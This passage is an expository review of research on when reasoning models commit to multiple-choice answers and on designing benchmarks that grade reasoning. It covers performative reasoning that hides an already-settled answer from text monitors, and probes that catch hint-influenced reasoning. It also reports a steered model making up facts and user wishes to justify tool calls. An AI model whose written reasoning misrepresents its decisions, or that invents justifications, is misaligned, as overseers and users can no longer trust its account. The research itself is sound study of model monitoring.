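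A signal that researchers can read from a model's activations is not always useful for steering the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) studied an arithmetic task in which a model searches for a solution and may go back and try again. The correctness of the reasoning could be read from the activations, but steering along the directions that represented it brought no consistent improvement. The experiment looked at the correctness of reasoning steps, not answer options, but the same caution applies to any probe that researchers have not tested with an intervention.

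### How the chosen content becomes a letter

Once a model favors 144 dollars, it still has to output the matching letter, B. Several studies have traced this last step by examining individual parts of the network. Each attention layer consists of many attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on six MMLU subjects on which it performed well. Just 45 of the model's roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect favoring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 parts from one question into the model as it answered a second, it mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

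Two groups of heads did the most interesting work:

- "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt.
- "Correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching label in the list, and then raise the probability of that letter.

The correct letter heads seem to rely partly on an option's position in the list, such as second, and partly on the familiar letters themselves. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the mechanism explained only part of the heads' behavior. Chinchilla could hardly do the task with digits as labels.

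Smaller models in the same family could not reliably take this step even with the usual letters. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent on MMLU, about chance, when it had to give the letter. It scored 32 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts instead, so it had learned a little that its letter answers didn't show. The largest version scored 68 percent by letter and 65 percent by text.

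*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found a similar division of labor in three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran the same question twice with the correct option in different places, then copied the last token's activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 was enough to switch the letter the model chose, and most of this effect came from a single attention head. The important layers were largely the same for copying a color, completing a HellaSwag text and answering MMLU questions. Producing the letter therefore seems to be a general skill, separate from knowing the answer.

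With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models first favored A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only in later layers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also had a fairly strong early preference for A, which had mostly disappeared two layers later. If such a preference lasted through the final layer, it would look like the token bias that reordering the options can reveal. The paper did not test that connection, and option bias may have other causes.

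Probing for the letter is the wrong way for an evaluator to detect an early choice, because before the reasoning starts a model may have already settled on 144 dollars without linking it to B. None of these circuit studies had the models reason in writing, though, so they don't show when a model links content to a letter if it writes several pages of reasoning first.

### Reasoning models and choices about tools

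Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than in the ordinary models. Steering changed only slightly more answers than a random push did, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer well. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle their answers mostly in the text they write, because reinforcement learning has trained them to use it.

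GPT-OSS 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the same model out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needs a different technique. The failure to steer it may therefore be due more to the method than to how reasoning models work.

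Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether the models chose to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, or to reply without one. Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. More than 80 percent of the time, this early prediction matched a second one made at the end of the reasoning.

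At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so general disruption can't explain the effect. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

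On one benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it had not done so before. Two language models, used as judges, compared the steered reasoning with the original and agreed on how to describe 58 of the 62 cases. They found that Qwen3-4B had made up facts or user wishes to support the call in 53 cases and had dismissed an obstacle it had noticed in the other 5.

Tool choice is convenient to test but easy to predict. The prompt often makes it plain whether a suitable tool exists, so the probe may be detecting a mismatch between the request and the tools more than a decision. When a four-option question takes a page of calculation, the model has far fewer clues to the answer before it starts writing.

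The experiment also provides evidence that the reasoning itself affected the decisions. When Esakkiraja and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, steering at the strongest setting changed only 18 to 29 percent of its decisions, compared with 26 to 62 percent with reasoning on. If the text had merely justified a decision already made, steering should have worked about as well without it. The difference may have arisen because the steered text further influenced the model as it wrote, or because the researchers steered at every token, so a longer text gave them more chances to change the outcome.

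Early signals in a model's activations may be useful to evaluators even when the role of the written reasoning is unclear. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a rapidly growing group of studies that decode answers from activations before the reasoning begins. In one of them, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to detect reasoning influenced by a planted hint. The probes used only activations from before the model wrote anything, yet they performed at least as well as monitors that read the whole text.

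## Tracking the answer while the model reasons

A probe applied before the first word checks for the answer only once, but a reasoning model may then write thousands of tokens. The answer can change during that reasoning, and if none was readable at the start, one must appear later. Researchers look for where the answer appears or changes by checking for it repeatedly as the model writes.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with three instruments. A probe predicts the final letter from the model's activations over all the text so far. A forced answer cuts the text off and makes the model choose at once. The third instrument is a monitor, a different language model that sees only the question and the text so far and has to infer which option the writer is heading for. On the coat question, the three might give these invented results:

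| Text so far | Probe | Forced answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B, 70% sure | B | No answer yet |
| "Twenty percent of 150 is 30." | B, 75% sure | B | No answer yet |
| "The raised price is 180 dollars." | B, 95% sure | B | No answer yet |
| "Taking off 36 leaves 144." | B, 99% sure | B | B |

In the first three rows, the model already favors 144 dollars, but its text does not show this. Boppana and colleagues use the term performative reasoning for text that still reads like a search for an answer when the model is already confident of one. Performative reasoning is similar to post-hoc reasoning, but whether text is performative depends on what a monitor can infer from it, not on what produced the answer.

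### How the instruments were built

The probe had to be more complex than one built from two averages. It learns which tokens matter most and combines their activations. Boppana and colleagues trained it on beginnings of the text of many different lengths. Its accuracy in predicting DeepSeek-R1's final letter on new MMLU questions, averaged over all points in the text, was 88.0 percent. A simple probe that used only one token's activations reached 31.9 percent, so the model evidently doesn't keep its answer in readable form at every token. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned letters, and it scored 28.2 percent. This check is weak because no probe could learn anything general from random letters.

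To force an answer, the researchers inserted the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening of the answer line, then recorded the probabilities of the four letters. The monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was instructed not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning. These instructions make the monitor less likely to report its own answer, but they also make it late to identify the model's answer when the text reviews the options evenly.

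### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on GPQA-Diamond and the easier MMLU-Redux. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU that marks faulty questions so that evaluators can leave them out. Accuracy here means agreement with the model's final choice, whether or not it was correct.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90 percent confidence before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved at more similar rates.

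To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each instrument's accuracy over the course of the text and compared the slopes at intervals of 5 percent:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85 to 95 percent over the text and the monitor's from 10 to 90 percent. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the measure is 0.70. If the probe climbs from 40 to 90 percent and the monitor from 30 to 80, both slopes are 0.50 and the measure is 0, even though the probe is 10 points ahead throughout. The measure therefore reflects how much the gap changes, not how large it is. The researchers also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe:

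| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between the benchmarks is very large. For GPT-OSS, the measure falls only by about half, so even on hard questions the other methods could detect its answer before its text revealed it. The probe's GPQA figures should be read with some caution, because the researchers trained it only on MMLU questions and it predicted only 50.7 percent of GPT-OSS's final letters on GPQA. But forced answers, which require no training, show the same pattern.

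A value near zero can also occur when some information about the final choice is readable early. At the start of R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final choice about 60 percent of the time. At least one of two independent random guesses would match it 44 percent of the time.

Boppana and colleagues attribute the contrast to recall, since most MMLU questions ask for a fact while GPQA questions require several steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B. On commonsense questions and MMLU, a probe could partly predict the answer within the first few tokens. In the Parity task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probability the probe gave the final answer rose from 0.51, about chance, with two digits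 left to count to 0.94 with one left.

Xu and colleagues call the early signal on easy questions a coarse gist. On almost every task, the letter their probe read at the start of the reasoning was correct less often than the model's direct answer, so the signal can't have come from a complete hidden calculation. But the probe used only one token's activations at a time and may have missed information spread over several tokens.

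### Larger models reveal the answer earlier

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole text, was 55.4 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64.5 percent for the 7-billion, 71.8 percent for the 14-billion and 73.4 percent for the 32-billion, compared with 88.0 percent for the full R1. In the smallest model, the probe could hardly read the answer until the second half of the text.

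A larger model knows more facts, so it may recall an answer that a smaller model has to reason out. That explanation fits the results, but the models differed in more than size. The smaller ones were all distilled, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their first answer after reasoning far more often than other kinds of models. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed in many layers, perhaps because their training was unstable. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from weaker probes.

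### What happens when the model backtracks

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these phrases were just as common when the answer was already settled, they would not reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor model to mark three kinds of turning point in the text: corrections of an earlier step, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 percent throughout. For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 responses met this threshold.

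Responses with steady high confidence had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The researchers conclude that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The rates support a weaker claim, since turning points were still about half as frequent in the steady responses as in the rest.

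The timing is even less clear. In R1's responses to MMLU questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared for R1 on GPQA and reversed for GPT-OSS on GPQA. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. Boppana and colleagues report no simple order in which the internal change and the words occur.

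The best example of a real change of mind is a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1's reasoning brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Someone who had stopped at 90 percent would have recorded the wrong final choice, so the answer can still change even after a highly confident reading.

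### Stopping early

If a probe can read the answer early, the model could stop there and skip the remaining text. This works only if the probe's confidence matches its accuracy, which it roughly did for R1 on both benchmarks.

In its abstract, *Reasoning Theater* reports token savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In the results section, stopping at 95 percent confidence on MMLU saved 68 percent of R1's tokens and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

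In a stricter test, Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then switched off its reasoning mode and took a direct answer if their probe's confidence was already high. At a cautious threshold, this skipped the reasoning on 12.4 percent of MMLU questions, 1.2 percent of GPQA questions and none of the Parity questions, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

Early stopping shows that much of the reasoning text was unnecessary for the overall score. It is weaker evidence about individual questions, because further reasoning would have spoiled some right answers and corrected some wrong ones. These changes can cancel out, leaving accuracy almost unchanged even though many answers differ.

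### Looking for a point of commitment

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence where a model settles on its answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence.

The rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Depending on the benchmark, Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. Before the boundary, the models often had some confidence in one or more other answers and then dropped them. After it, the forced answer rarely changed, although the models began sentences with words such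 as "wait" and "but" about as often as before.

Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on GPT-OSS 20B by changing numbers in its solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
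|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is not quite fair because when the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, leaving the model with only damaged text. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact solution before it. Even with that solution available, changing half of the later numbers altered 28 percent of the answers, so the later text can still influence the answer.

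The term "commitment boundary" also implies that the model has already settled on an answer, which a forced answer can't show. Once a model has written that the raised price of the coat is 180 dollars, it can do the last step internally and reply 144 when forced to answer. The boundary would fall at that sentence, even though the model may still have been one step from the answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the request pushes the model to settle on an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

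They also found, unlike Boppana and colleagues, that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. But they had excluded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, along with cases where reasoning raised its confidence only slightly. These exclusions removed the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues had found the earliest answers, so the two results are compatible. The exclusions also mean that the study can't show how often a model has an answer before it starts reasoning.

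*Reasoning Theater* and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* both look for early signs of the final answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses a stricter standard on arithmetic problems, counting an answer as committed only when the model gives it correctly at the current point and every later one. By that standard, answers usually settled near the end of the text, although probes could read the carried digits much earlier. The paper recommends also checking how strongly the model prefers an answer, whether the preference lasts, and whether changing the internal signal changes the output.

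### The candidate about to be named

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) raises the strongest objection to the probe results. A model that weighs several options in writing has to name them, and just before it writes "150 dollars", its activations must contain the information needed to produce those words. A probe that finds 150 dollars at that point may have detected the next words rather than the model's decision. An ordinary probe can't distinguish the two when the next candidate named is also the final answer.

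The researchers separated them with a paired test on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial logic problems in which nothing about a candidate's name or place gives the answer away:

1. Have the model write out its reasoning, and keep the solutions that end in the correct answer.
2. Find the first place where the model is about to name a wrong candidate and has not yet named the right one.
3. Take the activations at the token just before that name.
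4. Train one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another of the same kind to predict the final answer.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6 percent of the time, where chance was 23.4 percent. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, where chance was 18.6 percent. The difference between their margins over chance is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

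Llama 3.1 8B gave a difference of 0.58. The probe could detect the final answer in Qwen's text only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the concluding mention, 39.3 percent four tokens before, and 85.7 percent one token before.

A low score could mean that the probe was too insensitive to find the answer. To check this, the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, scoring 31.7 percent. However, the probe might still miss a natural signal that takes a different form.

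DecisionDepth is also a task where an early answer is unlikely, because Llama 3.1 8B scored at chance when it had to answer the problems directly. The experiment shows that a probe can appear to detect a decision when it is only predicting what the model will mention next, but it doesn't show that this explains the results on MMLU.

### A counterexample on MMLU

The same researchers then tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU in its reasoning mode, with a probe that combined activations over the whole text, as in *Reasoning Theater*. They used only positions where the next letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. This time the final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the next letter. At one of the two layers they had chosen in advance, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most frequent letter by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next letter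 beat it by 23.0 points. The other layer gave similar results.

The probe predicted the model's final letter 40.2 points better than the baseline even before the text had mentioned any option letter. Its predictions also matched the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 79.8 percent of the time and the correct letter 11.5 percent.

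*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe had all changed. An attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed when the next-mention probes for DecisionDepth did not train properly. Other checks failed too:

- On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the final letter was barely readable a quarter of the way through MMLU-Redux texts (29.4 percent, against a baseline of 26.7). That probe saw only the last 64 tokens. A control with shuffled labels also scored too high, probably because models tend to discuss the options in order, so the paper does not count this experiment as evidence.
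- Steering was supposed to show whether the signals affect the answer. In a preliminary check, it changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.
- In a further, exploratory experiment, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70 percent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. The two signals may therefore be largely separate, though the experiment was not designed to prove this.

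The objection does not undermine the finding that answers to easy recall questions are readable early. In the "New World Order" example, R1's answer was readable before the model wrote anything, when it was not about to name a candidate. Forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, match the probe readings on MMLU. It is still unclear when the model commits to an answer. The Python question shows that a confident reading can be reversed, and a forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning, which may differ from what it would choose if allowed to continue.

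*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports that in the same model, Qwen3-8B, a decision seemed to form during the reasoning. The model read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak up or stay silent. A probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66 before the model reasoned, barely above the 0.63 achieved from the conversation text alone, and with an AUC of 0.98 afterward. Mendi and Bent warn that the later probe may partly be reading what the model has just written.

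They also found that cutting the text off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format rather than losing the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler alone, so the content also had a modest effect.

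### The argument that reasoning is mainly internal

Early answers fit Wang's view that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, though Wang treats probe results without an intervention as only suggestive. The view would be weaker if experiments that held the amount of computation equal repeatedly showed that changing the text affected answers more than changing the hidden states did.

Parity looks like one of the exceptions Wang allows, where the model has to write out its steps. Qwen3-32B was at chance when it answered directly and scored 80.9 percent with written reasoning, and its answer became readable only when the count was nearly complete. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers before the boundary, the changes also strongly affected the answer. On these problems, the state that leads to the answer depends on what the model has already written. Neither result refutes Wang, because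 the model still processes every written step in its hidden states.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) offer the most striking support for the internal view. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning, one token at a time, into a prompt that asked for a direct answer, and noted which ones led to the correct answer. They used the successful and unsuccessful activations to calculate a direction for each question. Then, before the model wrote anything, they turned the last activation of the direct prompt once to point in that direction.

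Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary written reasoning. The model wrote an average of 19 tokens per question instead of 197, so most of the usual text was unnecessary once the model had the right starting point.

However, the starting point came from outside the model. The researchers needed the correct answer to sort the activations, which they took from reasoning the model had already written. The direction for a question may therefore contain the result of a calculation that the model first did in text. When the researchers averaged the directions for a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46 percent. The evidence for the internal view would be much stronger if a model could learn to predict the right direction from the question alone, but Mehrafarin and Konstas leave that experiment to future work.

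## Designing and reporting a benchmark that supports claims about reasoning

Most people who read a benchmark score can't probe the model's activations or cut off its reasoning, so they rely on the benchmark's designer to ensure that the score measures what it appears to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) calls this construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence for the ability a test is supposed to measure. A written exam on traffic rules may be a valid test of whether people know the rules but a poor test of whether they can drive.

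Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5 percent of them, and 40 percent used multiple choice for at least some questions. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

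### Four claims a score may have to support

People may use a correct answer to the coat question as evidence for any of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What post-hoc reasoning does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | It picks 144 dollars wherever that option stands | Nothing, if the early answer came from knowledge |
| It can derive the answer | It solves new versions of the problem | Removes the explanation as evidence |
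| It can derive the answer without options | It solves new versions with no list to pick from | Removes the explanation as evidence |
| Its explanation is the derivation | It needs the written steps, and its answer changes when they change | Contradicts it |

A model that has memorized how the two price changes combine can give the correct answer, whatever it writes afterwards. The two claims about derivation can also be true when the written reasoning is post hoc, because the model may have computed 144 in its layers. In that case, the written steps are not evidence that it did.

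Some questions can't support a claim that a model derived its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who has never met the term can hardly work out. A benchmark that mixes such questions with calculations should report scores for the two groups separately.

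### A procedure in six steps

A designer who wants to test all four claims can proceed in this order:

| Step | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write questions that are answerable without options | Experts must check that only one answer fits | Favors subjects with definite answers |
| 2. Rotate the options | Four runs per question | Misses a preselected content |
| 3. Run a choices-only check | One more run | Measures what the options reveal, which the model may not have used |
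| 4. Collect the reasoning and a free answer before showing the options | A second model to compare answers | The second model can make mistakes |
| 5. Grade the reasoning separately | Many hours of human work, or an automatic judge | Sound reasoning can still be post hoc |
| 6. Report every score | A longer report | Readers may quote only the highest number |

The first step is hard because many existing questions depend on their answer options. Chandak and colleagues had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and kept those that were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. They report that this cut the data by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They suggest writing more specific questions from the start or listing several acceptable answers for each.

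The questions should also be new to the model. Nwadike and colleagues recommend publishing a program that generates fresh versions. The coat might cost 170 dollars, for example, and its price might change by 15 percent, so remembering the original answer of 144 would not help. But a model trained on thousands of similar problems may still recognize the pattern, and such a program cannot produce new history questions.

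Automatic checks can catch some badly written questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether a question's options allowed a shortcut, and compared its answers with human judgments. GPT-5 agreed with the human judgments 82 percent of the time, while a judge that always answered "no shortcut" would have agreed 64 percent of the time. GPT-5 is therefore good enough to flag questions for a person to read, but not to approve a benchmark.

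Rotating the answer options lets the designer measure both average accuracy and the share of questions the model answers correctly in all four orders. A model that guesses at random gets all four right on only one question in 256. But the stricter measure also excludes questions that a competent model gets wrong once by chance, so a report needs both figures.

A benchmark report should give the choices-only score, which the model gets when it sees the options without the question, alongside the main score. Subtracting it from the main score would assume that the model uses the options in the same way when it can also read the question. If the choices-only score is far above the baseline, the designer can fix the options, which may introduce new faults, or rely on answers the model writes without seeing any options.

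### Comparing a free answer with the reference

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* recommends having the model reason before it sees the options, but the designer still has to grade the free answer. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the free answer and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing without having to solve the problem itself.

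They tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check. They graded its answers in several ways and compared each set of grades with the software's verdicts. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
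| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of the option texts | 0.07 |

The 0.26 means that picking the right option for a problem is a weak sign that the model can produce the answer itself, not that multiple-choice grading is inaccurate. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model got the multiple-choice version right and the free-response version wrong. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests.

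Many answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are phrases, so people graded the answers that four models gave without seeing the options. The best answer-matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. On the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 percent without the options, and the best model tested reached only 60 percent.

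Newer models also score lower without answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and had a panel of five models grade the answers by majority vote. For the 11 models that could be compared in both formats, mean accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91 to 77 percent. Some of this drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options.

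Removing the answer options does not always make a question harder. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult medical cases with and without options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. In 10 of these, the model failed with options and passed without them, though six of the 10 came from a single case about the cervical spine. The sample is too small to show which format is harder in medicine, but it shows that a total score can hide changes in both directions.

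Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, because the models wrote longer replies when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, found their answer was not listed, and then tried again or went through the options one by one.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit under answer matching by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Until someone does, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

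### Finding the answer in the reply

Even a lettered answer can be hard to score once the model has written a page of reasoning around it. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared two ways of extracting the letter. One searches for fixed patterns such as "The answer is", and the other uses a small language model trained for the purpose. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux:

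| Prompt | Pattern search | Trained extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning, no fixed format | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% |

Asking for reasoning made no difference to accuracy when answers were extracted by pattern search, but raised it by 2.3 points when they were extracted by the trained extractor. The second result is probably closer to the truth, since the trained extractor agreed better with human readers and the pattern search found no answer in 8.2 percent of the replies with reasoning. A benchmark designer could easily mistake an extraction error of this size for evidence that written reasoning is useless.

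The extractor rarely flags replies whose reasoning contradicts their final answer, a fault that matters more for post-hoc reasoning. In one such reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa". Human readers marked these replies as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the final line gave another, and their larger extractor flagged 1.9 percent of them. A benchmark may reasonably score the final letter, but it should also count these contradictions, because the stated reasoning can't have led to the choice.

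Extractors can also answer the question themselves. When Molfese and colleagues gave them replies that chose no option, the smaller extractor still returned a letter up to 96.9 percent of the time. Designers should check a sample of extractions by hand and give unanswered questions their own category, because failing to reach an answer is a different failure from choosing a wrong option. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested 15 models on statistics exams, does this. GPT-5 reasoned without reaching a definite answer on 19.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions.

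### Grading the reasoning as well as the choice

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people grade the reasoning and the final choice separately. The study used 300 grade-school math problems with five options each, the last of which was always "Something else". Graders counted the reasoning as correct only if every step was correct.

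| Model and condition | Correct choice | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5, "Something else" always correct | 16.7% | 80.0% |

The models often chose the wrong option after reasoning correctly. Some converted a unit or a decimal incorrectly when comparing their result with the answer options, and others kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers instead of choosing "Something else". For these models, the multiple-choice score understates how often they can solve the problem.

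On a set of logic problems where "Something else" was always the correct option, GPT-4o chose correctly on 83.7 percent but reasoned correctly on only 41.8 percent. At least 41 percent of its answers were therefore correct choices with faulty reasoning. A model that reaches an unlisted answer, even a wrong one, can pick "Something else" and be marked correct.

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, gave credit for an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. It tested 21 models on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services, requiring them to choose an answer and justify every option. Scores were 10 to 45 points lower than when only the answer was graded. This drop isn't the share of answers that were lucky or post-hoc, because a model that correctly calculates 144 has solved the coat problem even if it explains poorly why someone might have arrived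 at 156.

The result also depends heavily on who grades and how. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three small models and counted any score below 0.8 as flawed. By that standard, 59 percent of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on GSM8K had flawed reasoning. Human graders in Song and colleagues' study accepted every step of the same model's reasoning on 81 percent of problems drawn from GSM8K, including some it answered wrongly. The problems and prompts differed, but the size of the gap suggests that much of it comes from the grading.

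Nwadike and colleagues propose two measures that make the standard explicit:

step validity rate = average share of valid steps per explanation

verified solution rate = share of explanations in which every step is valid

If one explanation of the coat problem has four valid steps and another has three valid steps and one false one, the step validity rate is (1 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.875, and the verified solution rate is 0.5. The verified solution rate penalizes long reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time, and a reasoning model that corrects its mistake still fails. To score such models fairly, benchmark designers have to decide whether a corrected error counts as an error.

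Software can check arithmetic, but checking most other reasoning takes a person or a judge model. Ku graded reasoning on the law school test against the official explanation for each of the five options. A text earned one point for judging an option correctly and another for giving the right reason, for a maximum of 10. The average score, scaled to a maximum of 1, was 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of this gap follows from the scoring. A text that argues for a wrong option is wrong about both that option and the correct one, so it loses four of the ten points regardless of what it says about the other three options.

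For many commercial models, the designer can't grade the original reasoning. Ku notes that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary of it. A summary may leave out false starts and errors, so a good grade for it is weaker evidence than a good grade for the full text.

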